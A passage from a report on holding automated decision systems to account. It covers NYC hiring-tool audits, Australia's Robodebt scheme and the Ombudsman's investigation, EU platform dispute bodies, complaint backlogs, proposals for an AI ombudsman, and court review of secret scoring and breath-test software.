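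Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can keep using it under that law, though other discrimination law still applies. As Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audit results. They had 155 Cornell students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers to correct mistakes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12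 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results might be different for warehouse work, for example.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

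Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because anyone who sues them for discrimination could use it as evidence, and such a case could cost far more than the city's penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

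In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier result than it seems, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

Their more serious findings concern what the numbers measure. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real decisions, and in at least one case the auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. For tools that score candidates, the auditor reports how many people in each group score above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. The lender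 also has its own cut-off, refusing anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 8%. The same share of men and women could fall in the safer half of applicants, yet the lender could still refuse them at very different rates.

Most audits also lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom succeeded, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

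Suppose the lender approves 40% of men and 350 of 1,000 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.88. If another 200 applicants never stated their sex, the women's approval rate could be anywhere from 29%, if all 200 were women who were rejected, to 46%, if all were women who were approved. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.15. Using this method, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. These assumptions are deliberately extreme, and when the researchers assumed instead that people with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

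The rules allow an auditor to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. A Native Hawaiian applicant would usually learn nothing from the audit, even about her own group.

### Enforcement that waits for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarises the findings. They write for DCI Consulting, which benefits from stricter enforcement because it sells the audits the law requires. The firm produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

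The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found very little wrong. The Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Because the department's review covered only companies that had published audits, it could not have caught an employer that ignored the law altogether.

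The department otherwise relied mostly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's public hotline, most of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the matter to the employer she was complaining about. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and had rarely used it.

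The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including clearer instructions for complainants and more help from the city's technical staff. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

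The number is low because a rejected candidate generally can't tell whether an algorithm scored her, whether the law covers it, or whether an audit exists, while the loan applicant at least knows that she repaid her debt. The candidate also can't sue under the law, and the employer doesn't have to offer her a human review unless another law requires it.

### Getting hold of data about people

Employers often lease their software, so they and the auditors they hire usually lack the vendor's training data. Raji and colleagues describe a voluntary audit of the hiring-software company HireVue in which the auditor reviewed the documentation for one assessment and did not independently test the data or the models. They consider poor access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. All the established audit schemes they compared give the auditor some confidential information, so they reject trade secrecy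 as a reason to deny AI auditors access.

Privacy is a better reason, but protecting it creates a difficulty for auditors. Before sharing records with an outside auditor, an organisation may remove names and other details, add random noise, or replace the records with synthetic data, which are artificial records with similar statistical properties. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits to test how these measures affect the results. It used one model that predicts whether people will reoffend and another that predicts healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor had to estimate whether outcomes differ between groups, which is one of the simplest tasks in the field.

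The auditor received summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. For the individual records, the researchers found that common ways of minimising and anonymising data could increase the auditor's error so much that her conclusions became unreliable. A company could therefore appear cooperative by handing over data that hides the differences the auditor wants to measure.

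Noise distorts summary statistics less, because adding or removing one person hardly changes a total. An auditor could calculate the lender's impact ratio from the number of men and women who applied and the number of each the lender approved. But she couldn't find the repaid debt in those numbers. Synthetic records wouldn't help either. The process that creates them can leave out unusual people, and if the auditor did find a suspicious refusal, there would be no real applicant for her to contact.

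To help an individual, an auditor needs real records and a way to trace a record back to a person. She may not need names, because the lender could replace them with codes and keep the key. This would protect applicants' privacy from the auditor fairly well, but then only the lender could tell an applicant about a mistake.

### Audits that start from complaints

Raji and colleagues propose a national incident reporting system to connect complaints and audits. People could report harm from an algorithm, and regulators would use the reports to decide which systems to audit. They model the proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration's practice of collecting reports of side effects and looking more closely at products with repeated complaints.

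For loans, the main benefit might be that reports about different lenders end up in one place. Suppose twelve people each report that a different lender counted a debt they had already repaid. Each lender sees one odd case, but a regulator that sees all twelve could find out that the lenders buy data from the same supplier.

The rest of the proposal addresses the faults that later turned up in New York. An oversight board, modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal, would set standards and decide what an audit must cover. The board would also set the terms of auditors' access. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditors, or a central fund would pay them, to keep them independent of the companies they audit. All results would go into a registry, at least in summary, so that a company could not hide a bad one.

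Some evidence suggests that complaints are a useful guide. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' performance at later inspections. But they also report that people in low-income and minority areas are less likely to tell their city about problems in their streets. Research on complaints about financial companies has found a similar bias, although an early study found, if anything, more complaints from minority neighbourhoods. People harmed by an algorithm may also lack the words to describe what went wrong. Regulators who chose targets only by counting complaints could easily neglect the lenders whose customers complain least, so a sensible system would probably also keep some random audits.

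Of the 13 audit schemes that Raji and colleagues compared, only three allow complaints to trigger an audit, and in all three a public agency does the auditing. This may be because a private auditor whom the lender hires each year has little reason to invite criticism of her client.

In this proposal, the regulator uses complaints mainly to decide where to look, and a complaint does not have to lead to a decision on the complainant's own case. An applicant who was refused a loan could report the refusal, see the regulator audit the lender, and read in the registry that the lender had corrected its data, but still not have a loan.

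### What an applicant could prove with the report

Suppose 10,000 women applied for the first-time borrowers' loan and the lender approved 3,000. At the men's rate of 40%, it would have approved 4,000. If the men and women who applied were equally good risks, about 1,000 of the 7,000 refused women would have got the loan without the gap, but the ratio doesn't show which ones. On these figures, each refused woman has about a one-in-seven chance of being among them, so the lender could tell every one of them that she would probably have been refused anyway.

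That is too weak to decide her case on its own, because civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. It could still give a lawyer grounds to demand evidence of how the model treated her, or to bring a claim on behalf of all 7,000. This helps explain why companies prefer not to publish such figures.

An audit can prove much more about an individual case when it uncovers a rule. In the iTutorGroup case, any older applicant could point to the software's age filter as the reason for her rejection. If an auditor established that the lender's import had ignored every repayment since March, an applicant who had repaid in April would need only her receipt to show that the error affected her.

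A clean audit result does little to rebut someone with that kind of evidence. In the example of the 2,000 wrong decisions, the impact ratio was exactly 1, yet each of the 1,000 people wrongly refused had as good a case as they would have had without an audit. The lender might cite the result anyway. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

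The receipt proves that the lender used wrong data, but not that she should have had the loan. Without the old debt, the model's estimate of her chance of default might fall from 12% to 7%, which is below the lender's limit, or only to 9%, which is not. To find out, somebody has to rerun the model on her application with the correct record, and the lender may have no duty to do that.

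## Ombudsmen and complaint bodies

A loan applicant who has a receipt for a repaid debt needs someone who can make the lender look at it, and an ombudsman does this kind of work. Sweden created the office in 1809, and many countries now have at least one ombudsman, usually to investigate complaints against public agencies. Some industries have their own. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service hears complaints against lenders and, unlike most ombudsmen, can bind the company if the customer accepts its decision.

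### From a complaint to a recommendation

Complaining to an ombudsman is normally free and requires no lawyer. The ombudsman's staff first check that the office covers the agency and that the person has already given the agency a chance to fix the problem. They then ask the agency for its file and its reasons, and most ombudsmen can compel it to hand over documents. They judge whether the agency followed the law and treated the person fairly, a broader test than most courts apply. If it did not, they recommend a remedy, such as a new decision, an apology or compensation.

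If an agency refuses an ombudsman's proposal, the ombudsman can publish the refusal or report it to parliament. The office therefore relies mostly on embarrassment, which seems to work on bodies that care about their reputation. In 2025 EU institutions accepted 89% of the solutions the European Ombudsman proposed during inquiries and 78% of the suggestions it made at the end of them. These are the office's own figures, and an ombudsman who knows that agencies can refuse may propose only what they are likely to accept.

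An ombudsman can also open an investigation on the office's own initiative, often after receiving many similar complaints. Suppose a fifth of the lender's debt records come from one supplier, and ten applicants, all with records from that supplier, complain about debts they have already repaid. If the supplier had nothing to do with the errors, the chance that all ten would involve its records is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. An investigator with all ten letters would check that the complainants had not found each other through a campaign against the supplier, then investigate the supplier.

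### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-documented case of an ombudsman investigating an automated system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed what happened from internal emails and sworn evidence.

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on the amount, but the tax office holds annual figures. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual earnings, spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported. If the average was higher, the department inferred that she had under-reported and asked her to prove otherwise. If she could not, it demanded repayment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes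 these steps.

A casual worker might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. To clear herself, she must find payslips that may be several years old, because the scheme went back to 2010–11. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady wages but fails for those with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits.

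The department had good reason to know this. According to a government summary of the Royal Commission's report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released under freedom of information law, the department found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand. In a pilot the following year, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, so they could not show that the average was wrong.

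In 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The online system began full operation in July 2016.

### What the departments kept from the Ombudsman

Complaints multiplied over the following months. On 10 January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative and requested documents, including legal advice (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman Gives Evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023).

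Six days later officials met the Ombudsman's staff. Everyone present from Social Services knew that the scheme relied on averaging and knew of the 2014 advice, but nobody mentioned it. The department then asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for a new opinion, which approved averaging as a last resort. The inquiry later found that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

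In February the Ombudsman's staff asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging, and the department held back the 2014 advice. The staff might never have seen it if the Department of Human Services had not separately given them a 2015 briefing that referred to a change in the law, after which they asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions but falsely said that the older one concerned an earlier version of the scheme, which had since changed to address the legal concerns. Human Services had draft advice of its own that fell within the request but did not send it.

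On 10 March the Ombudsman's office sent Social Services a draft report for comment. The head of the department replied that the scheme complied with the law. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked whether the department held any. The Ombudsman gave this assurance substantial weight and printed his letter as an appendix to the final report, which came out in April.

InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, told the inquiry he had doubted the departments' legal advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal. His draft had raised questions about the robodebt scheme's legality, but the final report left them out. The inquiry found that he should at least have obtained or recommended outside legal advice, and that the omission gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy",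 as The Canberra Times reported.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that the Ombudsman determined the scheme complied with the law, whereas the Royal Commission criticised him for avoiding the question. Both departments cited his report when they defended the scheme. The minister who took over in December 2017 said he had relied on it, and six months later he approved a plan to stop some debtors from leaving the country.

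Another outside expert had even less effect. The Department of Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers in early 2017 to help fix the scheme. The consultants had nearly finished a critical report when, the inquiry concluded, the head of the department decided not to receive it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a former deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions by her and others would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It also found that a Human Services official had misled colleagues while they were preparing the cabinet submission. It cleared the other four people the inquiry had referred to it, including the former head of Human Services.

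### The tribunal rulings and the end of the scheme

People could also appeal against their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions one case at a time. It set aside several debts that were based on averaging. On 8 March 2017, two days before the Ombudsman's draft went out, it ruled that averaging was unlawful because an annual figure was not enough evidence of what a person had earned in a given fortnight.

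The tribunal reached this answer without the departments' secret legal advice, by reading the law and asking whether the evidence proved one person's debt. The Ombudsman saw much more of the scheme but accepted the departments' word on the most important point.

The department did not appeal and kept using averaging for everyone else. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official in charge of the department's appeals branch admitted she had never read the decision. A ruling on one debt did not bind the department in other cases, and the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level welfare decisions, so other debtors and their lawyers had little chance of learning about it. When a new head of the department heard about a similar decision in 2018 and asked whether the department had made an error, her chief lawyer told her it had not.

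The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, concluded that aspects of averaging broke social security law. In November the Federal Court declared a debt unlawful in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient represented by Victoria Legal Aid. The government eventually cancelled the debts it had based on averaging and repaid the money.

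The departments had by then wrongly taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and a 2020 settlement came to A$1.2 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The larger figure may include people who received a demand but paid nothing.

An individual challenge therefore succeeded where the broader investigation had failed. But Amato had free lawyers, and the case came roughly three years after the complaints that prompted the Ombudsman's investigation. By then, thousands of people with equally flawed debts had paid.

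### Experts who depend on the body they are checking

The Ombudsman's staff had the expertise to notice that the documents were inconsistent, but they had no independent way to find out which explanation was true. A power to compel documents is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which documents exist, and the officials who could have told the staff were defending the scheme.

Concealment is only part of the explanation, though. The office had the 2014 advice from 1 March, and the averaging method was public knowledge. Any independent lawyer could have compared the method with the statute. The office could also have tested the method on complainants' payslips or asked frontline staff, one of whom had been raising concerns since early 2016. Senior officials controlled none of these sources, and the Ombudsman made too little use of them.

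The Royal Commission recommended that officials have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, that the Ombudsman get a further power to obtain information, and that the office keep a log of its communications with the agencies it investigates. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in force. These changes should help with careless or reluctant officials, but a duty to assist probably does less against officials who are prepared to lie, because someone still has to discover the lie.

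The lender has the same advantage over an ombudsman. It can show the investigator an applicant's file and say that the model gave the old debt little weight, without giving her a way to check. A better investigator would ask the applicant for the receipt, ask the creditor when it received the money, and watch the lender rerun the application with the debt removed.

### Appeals against online platforms

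Social media companies make far more decisions than any lender, mostly with software. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users can take a dispute over one of these decisions to a certified outside body. Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission explains in *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act* that complaints can come from people whose posts or accounts a platform has restricted and from people who reported a post that the platform left up.

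National authorities certify the bodies for independence and expertise and, according to the European Commission, can revoke the certificate. Nine bodies in eight countries are certified. Platforms pay for the procedure, which is generally free for users, though the Hungarian body charges a nominal fee. Decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made more than 10,200 decisions in an average of 65 days. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) of them. In the other 7,378 cases, 72% of all decisions, the platform had not supplied the material, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these defaults as reversals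 would raise the overturn rate to 88%.

The centre's results also depended on who held the evidence.

| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions with the content reviewed | Platform overturned, where reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left a reported post up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

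The centre can open a post that is still online through its link, but only the platform can supply a post it has removed or the last post before it suspended an account. In many suspension cases, the platforms said they could not find the post or sent the text of the user's profile instead. YouTube sent nothing during the centre's first reporting period, and its spokesperson blamed missing privacy safeguards, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since sent its first items.

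These percentages help show which rules to examine, but they do not estimate how often platforms get decisions wrong, for the same reason that medical overturn rates are not error rates. The centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases where they had left up a post reported as hate speech, which suggests that something is wrong with how they apply that rule, at least to the posts that people dispute.

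Under a default decision, a body that withholds evidence loses the case, which addresses the problem the Australian Ombudsman faced. But this works only if losing has consequences. Users who win by default often find that their account is still suspended, and the centre says frustrated users write to it about this every week.

Another certified body, User Rights in Berlin, tracks what platforms do after a decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok handled content as the body recommended in about 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but the gap between two companies under the same law is too large to dismiss. User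 Rights also reports that platforms' decisions were unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, though many of these rulings likewise rested on missing information.

If loan disputes worked this way, a lender that did not send the applicant's file within 30 days would lose. For the rule to help the applicant, the lender would then have to reconsider her application without the disputed debt. An order to grant the loan would go too far, because she might not be able to repay it.

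### When complaints outnumber the staff

Platforms already make too many decisions for outside bodies to review case by case. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Outside bodies reviewed a little over 1,800 cases in the same period, roughly one for every 90,000 internal appeals. Outside caseloads have since grown a lot. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. It may have kept up partly because it issues default decisions, which require no review of the content.

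The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. The office attributes the rise partly to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help with the EU administration. Its inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492, so the number of inquiries per 100 complaints fell from about 18 to 14.

That drop doesn't necessarily mean the office is neglecting good cases. Some of the new complaints fall outside its mandate, perhaps because a chatbot sent people to the wrong place, but staff still have to read them to find that out. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that the office has hired an AI officer and set up a taskforce to reduce misdirected complaints. The office has also looked at how AI could help with tasks such as summarising long documents, though not with decisions.

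In Britain, people who think a company has misused their data can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. John Edwards, then the commissioner, expected complaints to reach 75,000 in the year to March 2026, up from 40,000 two years earlier, and said the ICO would not investigate every one, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints soar but ICO insists ‘we won’t react to noise’*. Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner’s Office* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in June 2026 that the ICO had introduced a new framework for assessing and prioritising cases to deal with its backlog.

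A backlog grows quickly once complaints exceed capacity. If an office can close 40,000 complaints a year and receives 75,000, it ends the first year with 35,000 waiting. Someone who complains then would wait more than ten months, and after a second year like that, the wait would be about 21 months. Many people refused a loan would have given up or borrowed elsewhere by then.

Edwards had a reasonable argument for being selective, since a regulator that opens a case for every complaint has less time for investigations that could protect thousands of people. Two campaign groups disagree and are challenging the ICO's approach. Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) points out that the regulator received nearly 40,000 complaints in a year and issued two fines. That comparison is weaker than it looks because most complaints would not merit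 a fine even after a full investigation.

An office that selects complaints by seriousness or number will probably pass over a single complaint that is the first sign of a wider fault. At a minimum, staff could take a few minutes to record the company, the data supplier and the type of error before closing a complaint. They would then notice repeated complaints about the same supplier even if they had investigated none of them.

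An increase in complaints is partly welcome, since most people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it. It also gives investigators more cases to compare. Grouping similar cases is the obvious way to handle them, and Robodebt suggests how much work this could save, because hundreds of thousands of disputes depended on one legal question. If somebody had answered it for all of them in 2017, the department would have had far fewer files to reopen.

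Edwards resigned in June 2026, and a board will run the ICO's successor, the Information Commission, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A board might set better priorities than one commissioner, but it will inherit the same queue of complaints.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Several people have suggested an office that would deal only with automated decisions. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed that the UK government explore an AI ombudsman to support people affected by AI. The government's policy that year was to leave AI to existing regulators, including the ICO.

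The Royal Commission recommended only that Australia consider a new or expanded body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use. It also asked for a clear way for affected people to seek review, and for agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The status of the proposed body is less clear than that of the changes to the Ombudsman's powers. In late 2024, the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a legal framework for automated government decisions.

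The EU's AI Act did not create an ombudsman either, and complaints under it go to the market surveillance authorities.

With a specialist office for AI complaints, refused applicants would know where to go, complaints about different lenders would arrive in one place, and staff could learn what questions to ask about a model. But many AI complaints are ordinary complaints about credit, welfare or employment. The ombudsmen who already handle those subjects know the rules the decision should have followed, which a technical specialist may not. A small technical team shared by several existing ombudsmen would probably be cheaper and faster to set up than a new institution.

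Wherever the office was placed, an AI ombudsman would need more than the power to ask questions. The Australian Ombudsman asked the right question in February 2017 and received a false answer, and most Article 21 decisions rest on no evidence because the platforms don't send any. An AI ombudsman would depend much less on a lender's honesty if she could make it rerun a refused application in front of her and rule against it if it didn't comply. She would also need enough staff to review the application while the applicant still needed the loan.

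## Expert review of secret systems in court

A lender that has to rerun its model for an outsider will often object that the model is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Courts have dealt with this objection through closed-door review, in which the company shows the system to a judge, regulator or appointed expert, and the affected person relies on the reviewer's findings. This protects the secret and gives the person an examination she could not have carried out herself. But she can't watch it, and the reviewer knows much less about her life than she does.

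### A refusal over €10 a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its automated score. The agency went to court and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that nobody could work out from this how the agency had reached the score. The agency still told her nothing new, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

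She sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to specify what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert to work that out. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different people receive the same value (everyone aged 30 to 39 might get the same number of points, for example)

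The expert also wanted a way to check that the formula was genuine. A company could easily invent one that fits a single score, because countless sets of weights for ten factors can produce the same total. The expert therefore said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's, since an invented formula would be very unlikely to reproduce hundreds of real scores. The Vienna court had particular reason to be suspicious, because the information the agency gave her showed very good credit, yet its actual assessment had apparently made her too risky for €10 a month.

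### What she sees and what the authority sees

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach a result, partly so that they can contest the decision under Article 22(3). The company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step, because few people could follow either. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. The lender in the running example could write, "Without the debt on your file, we would have put your chance of default at 7% and approved the loan."

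If a company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

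The individual therefore keeps her right to her own data and to an explanation in plain language, and she still chooses whether to contest the decision. The authority or court examines the formula and other people's scores, and decides whether the secrecy claim is justified. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case on the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law, calls this a first step because consumers still have no right to get the agency's method directly.

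The ruling is less clear about who checks that the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority should verify it independently. The Court of Justice answered that the authority must balance the interests, but did not expressly tell it to recalculate the score. It did hold that if the Vienna court confirmed that the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it had shown the woman, the agency must explain why. The GDPR already entitles the authority to all the information it needs, and with the formula and her data it could recalculate the score quickly, but she would have to trust that it had done so.

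When one company sues another for misusing a trade secret, EU law lets the judge restrict who sees the documents, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must have access. The Court of Justice set no such minimum for a refused customer.

This ruling came more than five years after the first court's decision and sent the case back to Vienna. If an expert had charged €3,000 to examine the score, the fee would have equalled 25 years of payments on the phone contract. Few people could justify spending that much over a single refusal, so it makes sense to share the cost among everyone the system affects.

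### One examination for many drivers

New Jersey tried this with the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. Under state law, a reading at or above the limit is enough for a drunk-driving conviction. When twenty drivers challenged the machine's reliability, the state supreme court took up their cases together, paused drunk-driving prosecutions and appointed a retired judge as special master, an official who hears evidence and reports to the court.

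Draeger at first refused to show anyone its source code, so the special master had to rely on black-box tests, in which technicians gave the machine samples of known alcohol concentration and compared its readings. He concluded in February 2007 that the machine was reliable. The supreme court found this method quite persuasive, since a machine that always measures known samples correctly may not need further explanation. But convictions depended on the results, and after Draeger joined the case, the court let the defence have the code examined.

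The court set the terms in a 2007 order in *State v. Chun*. The drivers had to pay for the review and propose an independent software company. Draeger could object and suggest another, and the special master would choose if the two sides could not agree. The reviewers had 90 days to determine only whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath test results.

Two independent firms eventually took part, but both missed an important feature, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The machine measures each breath with infrared light and again with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. As fuel cells age, they react more slowly and give readings that are too low. When the machine detects this, its software raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two measurements. If the infrared reading is 0.100 and the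 fuel-cell reading is 0.092, the software could report the second as 0.094. Draeger had promoted the two measurements as independent. The court learned of the adjustment only when a Draeger programmer, Brian Shaffer, mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The judges decided that the adjustment was scientifically sound and too small to convict an innocent person.

An expert working for Draeger found the most serious error. If a driver's first two breath samples disagree too much, the driver gives a third, for a total of six readings. The machine should report the lowest acceptable one, but the software had room for only four readings and could lose the fuel-cell reading from the second sample.

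| Sample | Infrared reading | Fuel-cell reading |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.082 |

In this invented example, the second and third samples agree, so the correct result is 0.079. The machine drops the third decimal place and should report 0.07, below the legal limit of 0.08. But if it loses the 0.079, it takes 0.081 as the lowest reading and reports 0.08, and the driver could be convicted. Shaffer admitted introducing the error. The drivers' expert claimed to have found thousands of other errors, but the court saw no evidence that they were more than matters of programming style.

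The court accepted the machine on several conditions. The state had to recalculate every pending result that involved three samples and file its calculations with the court. The judges also rejected the margin the state had been allowing between samples as too wide, so the state had to recheck results based on two samples and could not use any that fell outside a stricter margin. Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training comparable to what it gave the state. In every case the prosecution had to hand over twelve documents about the machine's condition and testing.

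Drivers could benefit from these orders without understanding the code. Their printed reports already listed all six readings, so correcting the overflow error took only arithmetic. In *State v. Kuropchak*, the driver's file contained a certificate for a different batch of test solution from the one used to check the machine, a mistake that a review of the source code could not have found. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the judge should not have admitted the results without the required documents.

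The review also didn't cover the people who maintained the breath-test machines. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted findings that the results are unreliable if whoever calibrates the machine doesn't use a thermometer traceable to national standards. Similarly, a lender's model could have excellent code and still make wrong decisions because someone loads an old file every month. Anyone reviewing the model for 30,000 refused applicants would also have to look at how the lender uses it, and each applicant would still need the records for her own case.

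### An expert who could not repeat the calculation

Houston's teachers also had an expert but were less successful in getting the system opened to review. From 2011 the city's school district rated many teachers by how much their students' test scores had grown compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings and kept its methods secret from both the teachers and the district. It divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorted the results into five categories. A teacher with −1.99 was "below" average and one with −2.01 was "well below", although the difference meant almost nothing. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

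The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). Teachers facing dismissal were entitled to a hearing where they could see the evidence and question witnesses, but they could not check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

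The expert could judge the method in general, and accepted that there was fairly good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. That helped the district, since the judge ruled that using the scores was rational enough to satisfy the Constitution, even if they were a blunt tool. But nobody outside SAS could tell whether a particular teacher's score contained a data-entry mistake or a software error, and the district didn't check the scores.

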